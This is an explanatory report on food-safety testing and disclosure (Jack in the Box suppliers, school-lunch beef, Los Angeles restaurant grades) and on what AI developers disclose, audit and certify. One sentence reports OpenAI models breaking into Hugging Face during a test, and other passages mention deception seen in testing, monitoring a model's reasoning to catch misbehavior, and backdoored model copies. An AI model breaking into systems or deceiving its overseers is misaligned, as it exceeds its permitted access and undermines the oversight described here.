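The Peanut Corporation's customers relied on test reports they could not trust. Some other food buyers have had better evidence, and researchers have measured part of its effect. After a fatal outbreak in 1993, a US hamburger chain imposed strict testing requirements on its meat suppliers. In 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing letter grades that restaurants displayed in their windows.

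### What Jack in the Box asked of its suppliers

In early 1993, customers of the Jack in the Box chain fell ill with *E. coli* O157:H7, a dangerous strain of a common gut bacterium, and several children died. Suppliers delivered contaminated patties, and the restaurants did not cook them enough to kill the bacteria, so more care by either the suppliers or the restaurants could have prevented illness.

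Customers knew the chain but not its meat suppliers, so the chain's own sales, reputation and legal liability were at stake. It hired a new head of safety and changed its cooking procedures. It also canceled every contract with its patty suppliers and wrote stricter terms, which only two companies met, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Savvy buyers spur food safety innovations in meat processing*.

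One of the two was Texas American Foodservice, which had begun to redesign its safety controls the year before. Salay, Caswell and Roberts describe its program in a case study for the USDA Economic Research Service, a research agency of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The company ground beef trimmings from many sources into patties, and no step in its process killed bacteria. Since grinding can spread bacteria from one contaminated piece through a whole batch, the company tested at three stages:

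1. **Trimmings.** Staff rejected any bin warmer than 40°F. They sampled each supplier's meat at least once every 100,000 pounds, which for most suppliers meant every day. If a result was too high, they told the supplier at once and tested its meat more often.
2. **Ground beef.** They tested every 3,000-pound batch for *E. coli* O157:H7.
3. **Patties.** They took a sample from each production line every 15 minutes. They combined each hour's samples for an *E. coli* test, and each half-shift's samples for a test covering *Salmonella* and other bacteria. If a half-shift result was high, they tested backup samples.

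Small batches limit the loss from a bad result. Texas American produced about 150 million pounds of ground beef a year. If it worked 250 days, it made about 200 batches a day, so it lost about half a percent of a day's output when it rejected one. The company said its startup costs were very high, partly because it destroyed a lot of meat early on. By 2001 the program cost between a tenth of a cent and one cent per pound, or $150,000 to $1.5 million a year.

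The company used a DNA test that could detect a single bacterium in 125 grams of meat. At that sensitivity, it might have had to reject 30 to 65 percent of its product, depending on season and source. It therefore set a higher threshold, which it considered strict enough to prevent an outbreak. A buyer has to know the threshold to judge what a passing result means.

Texas American ran these tests itself, and a dishonest supplier could have done the same. But an independent laboratory and USDA laboratories had tested samples in parallel to validate the method. Jack in the Box set the standards, helped monitor the suppliers of raw meat, and specified which plants could supply them. Its contracts covered the cost of quality control, so Texas American had less to gain from skipping a test.

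This arrangement resembles the cheapest contract in the earlier worked example, in which the deployer bears the loss and pays for proven care. Jack in the Box still had to answer to its customers, so it had a reason both to cook the meat properly and to demand tests. But liability alone had not led it to make these demands before the outbreak, and Kellogg accepted certificates even though it was liable for its crackers.

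In interviews in 2001 and 2002, Texas American estimated that the program reduced the risk from its raw product by 80 percent, and said it had never had a recall. The company also moved from selling week by week to supplying under contract, and its sales grew by about 5 percent a year. A supplier with a safety failure could lose far more than a batch. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, Burger King ended its contract with Hudson Meats after Hudson had a huge recall over *E. coli*, and the loss of that contract forced Hudson out of the industry.

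### Whether demanding buyers get cleaner meat

The effect of buyers' tests is hard to separate from that of regulation, which also changed after the outbreak. In 1994 USDA began to treat *E. coli* O157:H7 in raw ground beef as illegal contamination and to test for it. Industry groups sued and lost. Food Safety News' *Policy changes since the Jack in the Box E. coli outbreak* (2013) quotes the court's finding that the program had at least partly succeeded in spurring preventive measures. A 1996 rule required meat plants to identify and control their main hazards.

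In *The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety*, Ollinger and Moore (2009) linked federal *Salmonella* tests from 2000 to data on each plant's equipment, contracts and compliance. They attributed about a third of the reduction in positive samples to rules that prescribe specific tasks, such as cleaning. Plants' own decisions accounted for the other two-thirds, including roughly 30 percent of the total that came from direct contracts in which a major customer offered a higher price, guaranteed purchases or some other inducement for safer meat.

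These shares are estimates from a single year's data and depend on the method. Ollinger and Moore (2008), in *The Economic Forces Driving Food Safety Quality in Meat and Poultry*, had estimated the share of private actions at about 80 percent. Plants' own decisions also include their responses to federal limits on bacteria. Demanding buyers may choose plants that are already clean, in which case less of the cleanliness is due to the contract.

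USDA buys ground beef for the National School Lunch Program from the lowest bidders that meet its standards, which are much stricter than the rules for beef sold to the public.

| | Beef for school lunches | Ordinary federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Test for *E. coli* O157:H7 | Every 2,000 pounds | At random, less than once a year per plant |
| Test for *Salmonella* | Every 10,000 pounds | At random, usually less than once a year per plant |
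| *Salmonella* tolerance | None | 11.3% of samples |

In *The Food Safety Performance of Ground Beef Suppliers*, Ollinger, Guthrie and Bovay (2014) studied 887 plants from 2006 to 2012, 54 of which USDA had approved to supply schools. The beef tested for schools was nearly free of *Salmonella*. Bovay later estimated that about 99 percent of shipments were free of it (Medical Xpress, 2018).

However, the beef that the same suppliers sold on the commercial market was no cleaner than other companies' beef. The school program's tests therefore seem to have improved the meat it bought without improving everything the plants made. Since federal rules tolerated some *Salmonella* in raw beef, a plant could presumably sell other buyers a batch that the schools would refuse.

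The school program's success also comes partly from which plants chose to bid. According to USDA Economic Research Service's *Strict standards nearly eliminate Salmonella from ground beef supplied to schools* (2015), 4.1 percent of commercial samples from approved plants that did not bid contained *Salmonella*, a higher rate than other commercial suppliers had. Plants apparently checked their own records and bid only if they expected to pass. This sorting serves the schools as well as an improvement would, but it does not make the meat sold to the public any safer.

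Food Safety News' *National school lunch program aces safety test* (2018) reports no sign of *Salmonella* or *E. coli* illness from school lunches between 2005 and 2014, compared with 79 outbreaks from commercial ground beef. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the commercial market is far larger and about two-thirds of the schools' ground beef came as finished products, mostly precooked. The school tests also shared a weakness with the peanut certificates, in that plants took the samples themselves, although independent laboratories tested them.

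### Tracing harm back to the farm

Restaurant chains usually buy from a few suppliers and keep records that let them trace a problem. Grocery stores were slower to demand proof of safety. A shopper who falls ill may not know which meal caused it, so the store and its suppliers may never face a claim. USDA Economic Research Service's *Weighing Incentives for Food Safety in Meat and Poultry* concludes that legal liability gives meat plants only limited incentives, which depend on the chance that someone identifies their products as the source of an illness.

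Pouliot and Sumner (2008), in *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality*, modeled a chain of farms, marketing firms and consumers in which either farms or marketing firms can make food unsafe. In the model, better tracing raises the liability costs that careless firms expect, so both farms and marketers supply safer food. Farms also have less reason to be careful when consumers cannot trace food to the marketer, because a claim has to reach the marketer before it can reach the farm.

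To see why both links matter, suppose a farm's spinach causes an average of $10,000 in harm a year, and the farm could prevent all of it for $3,000.

| Chance that victims identify the seller | Chance that the seller identifies the farm | What the farm expects to pay | Does the farm prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | $2,000 | No |
| 50% | 100% | $5,000 | Yes |
| 20% | 100% | $2,000 | No |

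Perfect records between farm and seller are enough in the second row but not in the third. Pouliot and Sumner also found that safety declines as the number of farms and marketers grows, and mixing could be one reason. If records lead only to a load of spinach from ten farms, and the ten split the bill equally, a farm that prevents its own contamination saves only a tenth of the bill. Texas American avoided this problem by sampling each supplier's trimmings before mixing them.

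In an earlier version of the paper, Pouliot and Sumner (2006) also noted that tracing helps firms show they did not cause the harm, which gives careful farms their own reason to keep records. But tracing is of little use to sellers unless they can recover money from the farm. Tracing contaminated paste to the Peanut Corporation did little for Kellogg, and a perfect record of which AI model gave a wrong answer would do little for a deployer whose contract caps the provider's liability.

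Inspection is subject to similar conditions. In *Do Inspection and Traceability Provide Incentives for Food Safety?*, Starbird and Amanor-Boadu (2006) list them as the accuracy of the inspection, the cost of failing it, the cost of causing illness, and how those costs are shared.

The FDA published a food traceability rule in November 2022. It covers foods such as leafy greens, shell eggs and nut butters, and requires each firm in the chain to keep records linked to a lot code and give them to the FDA within 24 hours of a request. The rule does not cover raw beef, which USDA regulates. Firms originally had until January 2026 to comply. The FDA proposed a 30-month delay, and in late 2025 Congress told it not to enforce the rule before July 20, 2028. Many large buyers can demand such records by contract in the meantime, but small buyers have less power to do so.

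### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years, but customers rarely saw the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county voted for grade cards a month later and began issuing them on January 16, 1998. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants with lower scores received a card showing their numerical score.

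The county issued a card after every inspection, but each city decided whether its restaurants had to display it. Inspectors visited about twice a year at random times, so some restaurants got cards months before others. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used these differences to estimate the effect of the cards. They combined three years of inspection results with quarterly revenue from tax records for 13,544 restaurants.

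Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points where restaurants had to display the card and by 3.3 points where they could choose. Jin and Leslie allowed for two changes in how inspectors calculated scores. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. With mandatory cards, it did:

| Grade | Change in revenue after mandatory cards |
|---|---|
| A | +5.7% |
| B | +0.7% |
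| C | −1.0% |

An average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so the difference between an A and a B was worth about $13,000.

Scores improved nearly as much when display was voluntary as when it was compulsory. Jin and Leslie caution against attributing this to unraveling, because restaurants may have expected their city to make display compulsory soon. Where display was optional, revenue did not differ reliably between grades. They suggest that customers thought a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. It is also unclear why restaurants had not displayed their scores before 1998, though they may have lacked a standard format that customers would recognize.

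Inspectors also changed how they scored. Once the cards appeared, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think inspectors most likely overlooked small violations to spare restaurants a B. Pollution auditors in Gujarat similarly reported many readings just inside the limit, although in their case the factories were paying them. But the restaurants probably did improve. Violations that are hard to overlook, such as broken toilets and poor ventilation, fell by about 19 percent.

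Jin and Leslie's most influential result was their estimate that mandatory grade cards reduced hospital admissions for food-related illnesses by 20 percent. They compared these admissions with admissions for other digestive disorders, in Los Angeles and in the rest of California, from 1995 to 1999. Officials and commentators cited the estimate in most of the later debates over restaurant grading that researchers have identified.

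### The health effect under re-examination

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, approximately reproduced the 20 percent result. They then tested it using hospital data extended to cover 1983 to 2009 and reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous than hospital admissions.

The longer record shows a *Salmonella* outbreak across Southern California, one of the largest in the state's history. It peaked around 1994 and appears to have come mainly from a single large egg ranch. Cases were already falling before Los Angeles introduced grades, and they also fell in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

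| Reported *Salmonella* cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had adopted the cards in 1998, though none had changed its grading policy. The model estimated a drop of about 24 percent in food-related admissions there, compared with 27 percent for Los Angeles in their reproduction.

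They also found that the model wrongly assumed that food-related admissions and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. Correcting this error reduced the estimated effect but did not remove it when they compared Los Angeles with the whole state. The corrected effect disappeared when they instead compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, or when they also counted illnesses caused by *Campylobacter*, another common source of food poisoning.

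In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but acknowledged that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the Los Angeles policy might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that the decline had begun in 1994 and that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles. They argued that if the policy's effect had spread, it should have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles, where inspectors needed months to reach every restaurant.

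The outbreak is the better explanation, but the cards may still have had some health benefit. With the longer data and the corrected model, the estimated effect of mandatory cards is close to zero, though the margin of error includes a fall of about 14 percent. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand.

Later research supports the finding that customers respond to hygiene scores, but it raises doubts about whether grades are reliable. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to others. Restaurants that received a prominent warning were less likely to get a second one. But Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious problems in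 how grading worked. In New York, inspectors differed so much from one another that grades were a poor measure of hygiene.

### Who asked, who checked and what failure cost

| Case | Who demanded the information | Who checked it | What a bad result cost the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut Corporation | Buyers who accepted its paperwork | Laboratories and auditors that it chose | Little before the outbreak, since it could ship anyway |
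| Jack in the Box | A chain liable to its own customers | The supplier, using a validated method and under the buyer's oversight | The batch, and possibly the contract |
| School lunches | A government buyer | Independent laboratories, using the plant's samples | The sale of that lot to schools |
| Los Angeles restaurants | The county, on behalf of customers | County inspectors | About 5% of revenue for a B instead of an A |

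The school-lunch study offers the best evidence that a buyer's tests keep contaminated food from reaching that buyer. The Los Angeles study is better evidence that sellers respond when a poor result loses them customers, but it also shows that inspectors may judge more leniently once a result has consequences. Neither study establishes how many illnesses the information prevented.

Few deployers could do what Jack in the Box did. A national bank might be able to set test standards for a model provider and refuse a version that failed, but a travel agency could not. In food, the government took on this task for schools and restaurant customers.

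AI differs from beef in a way that could help small deployers. A meat plant could keep its cleanest lots for the schools, whereas a provider often sells the same model to everyone. If the bank's tests led the provider to fix the shared model, the travel agency would benefit without paying for a test. The agency would not benefit if the provider fixed the problem only in a version or filter made for the bank.

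## What model developers publish about their models

A travel agency that cannot set its own test standards has to choose a model largely from what developers publish. Unraveling has happened only in part among developers. If it had worked fully, the published information would be enough, because even a mediocre developer would publish its results to avoid looking worse than it is. Nearly every large developer publishes scores for what its model can do. In 2025, about a third published risk tests when they released a model, and very few described their training data.

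### System cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a new model, usually on the day of release. It grew out of the model card, a summary of a page or two that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. The longest cards now run to more than a hundred pages. A typical one covers:

- the training data, often in a paragraph or two
- scores on tests of ability, such as mathematics or programming
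- how often the model goes along with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones
- attempts to trick it into ignoring its restrictions
- whether it could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network
- signs of deception or other behavior the developer did not intend
- the safeguards, and why the developer considered the model safe enough to release.

The developer's staff write the model card, choose most of the tests and decide which results to include. Outside groups sometimes test the model before release, and the card may summarize what they found. Some of the card's statements are much easier for outsiders to check than others.

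| Statement in the card | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| A score on a public test | Rerun the test, if the developer publishes its prompts and settings and still offers that version |
| The share of harmful requests refused, on the developer's own questions | Try similar requests, but not reproduce the figure |
| Results for a version without safeguards | Nothing, unless the developer gives access to that version |
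| A description of the training data | Very little, beyond looking for traces of particular texts in the model's answers |
| A statement that an outside group tested the model | Ask the group, or read its own report |

Developers rarely supply what the first row requires. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 of 13 developers had published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM had released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only IBM had done so for tests of risk. No developer reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

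Experts who read the cards closely are also limited by what developers publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compared the latest cards and research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on whether people can catch a model's misbehavior by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI was the first to report, as part of a standard release, how much it helps to read that reasoning. The researchers recommend repeating the comparison with deeper access than public documents allow.

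A card also describes the model as it was on release. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores providers on what they disclose about later changes, and treats a low score as a lack of public evidence, not as misconduct. In the 2025 index, every developer kept a public change log, but six of the 13, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, had not published their rules for naming and retiring versions.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

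The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other US universities have run since 2023, is the most systematic record of what developers disclose. It works as follows:

1. The researchers write 100 yes-or-no criteria. About a third concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, a third the model itself, and a third its distribution and use.
2. Each company reports on its main model, criterion by criterion. If it declines, the researchers may search its public documents themselves.
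3. Two researchers score each answer separately and then settle their disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89 percent of the scores from the start.
4. The company sees its scores and can object or clarify. In 2025 this stage added almost ten points to the average score.

A company earns a point for a clear statement, whether or not the result it reports is good. It can also earn some points by explaining that it does not have the information and naming the firm that does. The index therefore measures openness, and a high score is weak evidence of safety.

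| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Lowest and highest | 12 and 54 | 33 and 85 | 14 and 95 |
| Who prepared the evidence | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |
| Criteria | Original 100 | Original 100 | Revised, with only 9 unchanged |

The rise in 2024 was partly due to the new method, which let companies publish facts in their reports to the index that they had never made public. On average, they did so for nearly 17 criteria.

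The average score fell in 2025 for three reasons, and their effects can't be separated using the average alone. One reason is the change in which companies were included. The nine companies that appear in both years had an average score of about 49, down about 6 points from about 55, while the overall average fell by 17. The five companies that dropped out had averaged about 63, and the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22.

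Another cause is that the researchers wrote 55 new criteria and revised 36 others, often making them stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list those it specifically trained for. The evidence also changed, since Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 in 2025, and the others averaged 25. Some of that gap probably reflects facts that only the company could supply, and some reflects a general reluctance to disclose.

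The third cause, for which there is direct evidence, is that some companies withdrew information. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but later stopped doing so. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta had given the number and type of chips it used for an earlier model, but gave only the type for Llama 4, for which it published no technical report. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Two companies' scores rose, with IBM going from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72.

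Within one edition, comparisons are safer. The table gives the average share of criteria that companies met in 2025 on selected subjects.

| Subject | Share met |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 37% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
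| Release, versions and terms | 69% |
| Advice and tools to help customers reduce risks | 75% |

The subjects at the bottom are those a customer needs to use the product at all. Even on these subjects, developers often describe a safeguard without evidence that it works. Eight developers listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported tests of the safeguards' effect.

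The December 2025 edition still appears to be the latest, since *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a November study, relies on it. Newer studies of narrower questions found similar gaps. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applied 24 of the index's criteria, all about the first and largest stage of training, to 41 model releases. Releases that offered only the finished model for download met about 5 criteria on average, while fully open-source projects met about 16. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with a full account of its data. A deployer that can download a model may therefore know no more about its training than one that rents access.

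### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Because companies can be liable for false statements, these filings are closer than system cards to the disclosures of Grossman's seller, who cannot lie. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) tested whether the filings had covered the harms that later occurred.

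The study covers 9,001 incidents from three public databases, from January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and a person who checked samples of each largely agreed with the main model. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed reports both before and after the incident.

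| Did the company disclose that type of risk? | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 |
| Only after it | 99 |
| Only before it | 7 |
| Neither before nor after | 950 |

Two Alphabet cases from November 2024 illustrate the method. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already disclosed. Changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, and Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in any filing before or after.

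Among companies with a current filing, the share warning of any harm from AI rose from 13 percent at the end of 2022 to 46 percent at the end of 2024 and 57 percent in the third quarter of 2026. But companies rarely seem to have been responding to their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company first disclosed a type of risk, and only 6 percent came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. More than a quarter of the 972 came in the first three months of 2024, during the second annual reporting season after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

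Tesla and Microsoft had disclosed several of these risks years earlier, but few companies followed them. Golding's model of testing allows for this pattern, because silence can be stable as long as everyone else is silent. Allmendinger and colleagues think the companies reacted to a common shock, although their data cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from the effects of the new laws and political attention that soon followed.

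Most of the warnings do not distinguish one company from another, so this wave was not unraveling in Grossman's sense. Microsoft warned in its August 2018 filing that "AI algorithms may be flawed," which a careful company and a careless one could both write. Companies also did not usually add detail after something went wrong. Only 1 percent of the 1,901 incidents led to a revision that referred to the specific product or harm, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent.

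The method counts even a general sentence as disclosure, which favors companies. In a sample of 94 matched incidents, the warning described the right kind of harm in 89, but in almost half of the sample it did so only in general terms. The databases also depend on news coverage, and five large companies account for 76 percent of the matched incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they were not filing such reports, so the study is better evidence about large listed companies that sell or use AI than about the developers of foundation models.

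Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58 percent of incidents when they had supplied the AI system, but in only 24 percent when they had used someone else's. They suggest that firms using AI may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss the ways an AI system fails.

### What European law makes providers hand over

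The EU's AI Act does not leave documentation to the market. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the provider of a general-purpose model to do four things:

1. Keep technical documentation, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities when they ask.
2. Give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems.
3. Follow a policy for complying with copyright law.
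4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open license are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk as defined in the Act.

The second duty is to document the model's capabilities and limits well enough for deployers to meet their own legal obligations, though the Act also protects the provider's trade secrets. The right to this documentation belongs to the firm that builds the system. If the travel agency buys a finished chatbot from a specialist, the specialist can ask the model's provider for documentation, but the agency has to ask the specialist.

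A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into a standard Model Documentation Form, which shows who may receive each item. Providers that sign the Code promise to keep the form up to date and to answer deployers' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days.

| Information | AI Office, on request | Deployer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, outputs, license and how to connect the model | Yes | Yes | Not required, though usually published |
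| Size of the model | Figure | Range | Not required |
| Type and origin of the training data | Yes | Yes | Summary, including the main websites copied |
| How the provider selected and filtered the data | Yes | No | Not required |
| Computing power and energy used in training | Yes | No | Not required |
| Safety tests of the most powerful models | Yes, in a separate report | Not on the form | A summary, where needed to manage the risk |

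Deployers therefore learn more than the public does about how the model is built and how to connect it to their own systems, but the form contains little evidence about safety. An agency would learn what kinds of data the provider used and how long a question the model accepts. It would not receive the provider's tests of the model's legal advice unless it could persuade the provider that it needed them to understand the model's limits. Elsewhere, a deployer's contract determines what it receives beyond the public documents. A large bank may obtain test details under a confidentiality agreement, while a small agency usually receives only the system card.

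Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had signed the whole Code, and xAI had signed part of it. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed, though the Act still binds them if they offer their models in the EU. Signatories scored 11 points higher on average. Wan and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the Code, since it came out midway through their work, but they expect the public summaries to raise later scores on training data. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the Code.

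Compliance is possible, at least for developers who plan for it. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models against 21 criteria drawn from the Act's documentation rules. The average was 27 points out of 42, and scores ranged from 18 to 38. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose developers designed it with the Act in mind, scored highest.

For the first year, no one could punish a provider that ignored these duties. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

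Deployers can also complain to the Commission, which has opened a channel for firms that believe a model provider's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity falls short, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A complaint costs a small agency less than a lawsuit, and it does not depend on the liability cap in the agency's contract.

The Office's capacity is a weak point. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. The article also quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act. After OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

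### Why disclosure stops where it does

Developers and researchers offer several explanations for the gaps. Each predicts a different pattern of silence, so the index makes a rough test possible.

**Effort.** Preparing a report for the index takes work, and one company declined because its team was too busy. But companies had only four to six weeks to prepare, and AI21 Labs and Writer, both far smaller than Google, scored well above it. Developers already know most of the missing facts, such as the size of their training data. Effort better explains why nobody has run some tests, and may partly explain why no company reports the overlap between its training data and its test questions.

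The pattern of disclosure fits well with developers protecting trade secrets. Developers protecting their methods would be most secretive about data, computing power and design, and those with the most advanced models would disclose the least. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI disclosed less than the other companies about how they built their models, but slightly more about distribution and use. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the 100 criteria to protect its competitive position and intellectual property. IBM, which met every criterion on data and computing, put the cost of one of its models at about $10 million, so it may have had less to protect. Trade secrets do not explain why so few companies show that their safeguards work, since a company can publish a result without the method behind it.

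Google argues that exact figures could help attackers and competitors reverse-engineer its models, and that details of the training data could help someone tamper with that data. This is plausible for some facts, but eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their models from theft, where secrecy would seem easiest to defend. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) addresses models that developers use inside their own companies, where the concern is greater. It concludes that developers could mitigate most of the risk by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties. This approach would also protect most trade secrets, though deployers without access to the details would have to rely on someone else's interpretation.

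Developers that fear lawsuits would be expected to withhold facts that a plaintiff could use. Training data is the clearest case, because authors and publishers have sued several developers. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed, although news reports have described many such deals. Tests of risk show a similar pattern. Twelve companies published tests of their models' abilities, which help to sell the models, but only four tested the risks before release and reported the results at the same time. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) adds that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, the effect that Polinsky and Shavell found in their model. It suggests legal protection for companies that report. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI, both defendants in large copyright suits, were among the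 four that reported risks, so legal exposure alone does not make a company silent on every subject.

Companies should disclose more when their customers penalize silence more, and the 2025 scores fit this pattern. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more because they take on the model's risks. The groups are small, however, and Amazon, which sells to businesses, scored only 39. One company declined to take part, saying this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused firms. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs may also advertise their openness because they cannot compete with the largest developers on ability.

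The spread of scores is further evidence that developers lose little by staying silent. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14 in the same market and the same year, and Wan and colleagues conclude that current conditions neither force companies to disclose nor stop them. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and last and second-to-last in 2025. If deployers had treated this fall as bad news, both companies should have lost customers or had to cut prices, but no one has measured whether they did.

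Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' investor filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, compared with 2 percent for harms that fall on society at large, such as disinformation. They think the difference exists because, when a system fails, someone can make the company pay.

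## Audits, signed evidence and insurance for AI systems

If a provider's system card reports that its model gets 0.65 percent of legal questions wrong, a travel agency using the model has only the provider's word for it. The provider could sign the claim, let an outsider audit it, or run the test inside secure hardware that signs the result. An insurer could then decide whether the evidence is good enough to risk its own money on. Insurance connects indemnities with verifiable disclosure because the insurer pays when harm occurs, which gives it a reason to ask for proof beforehand.

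| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's word | The provider made the claim in public | Whether the claim is true |
| A signed statement | A named person or firm answers for the claim | Whether anyone checked it |
| A signed model file | The file came from the signer and has not changed | How the model behaves |
| A bill of materials | Which model, data and software the supplier lists | Whether the list is complete |
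| An outside audit | The claim fits the evidence the auditor had access to | Everything else, and later changes |
| A test in secure hardware | This model got this score on these questions | Whether the questions resemble the deployer's |

### Signatures on models

A signed statement is reliable only to the extent that the signer would lose something if it were false, as the forms that US agencies collected from software suppliers showed. A signature on a model file is more reliable, but it shows only that the file has not changed since it was signed. The developer computes a hash of each file that holds the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), lists the hashes in one record and signs it. As with a signed build record, anyone who downloads the model can then detect a tampered copy, such as one that a criminal has retrained to contain a backdoor. But the signature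 does not show whether the developer built the model carefully.

The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. An agency could list the hash of its chatbot's model in its bill of materials and look for the same hash in an audit report. This helps only deployers that hold a copy of the model.

### Four levels of audit

An audit's value depends on how much the developer lets the auditor see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information check the safety and security claims of the most advanced AI developers. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and gives a very rough cost estimate for each.

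| Level | Length | Access | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its interface, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Problems the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
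| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs on all hardware, and inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. It might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the company's own tests and check whether the company followed its release procedure. It would also compare statistical patterns in the answers of the model it tested and the model on sale to confirm that they are the same model, which would help deployers who have no model file to check.

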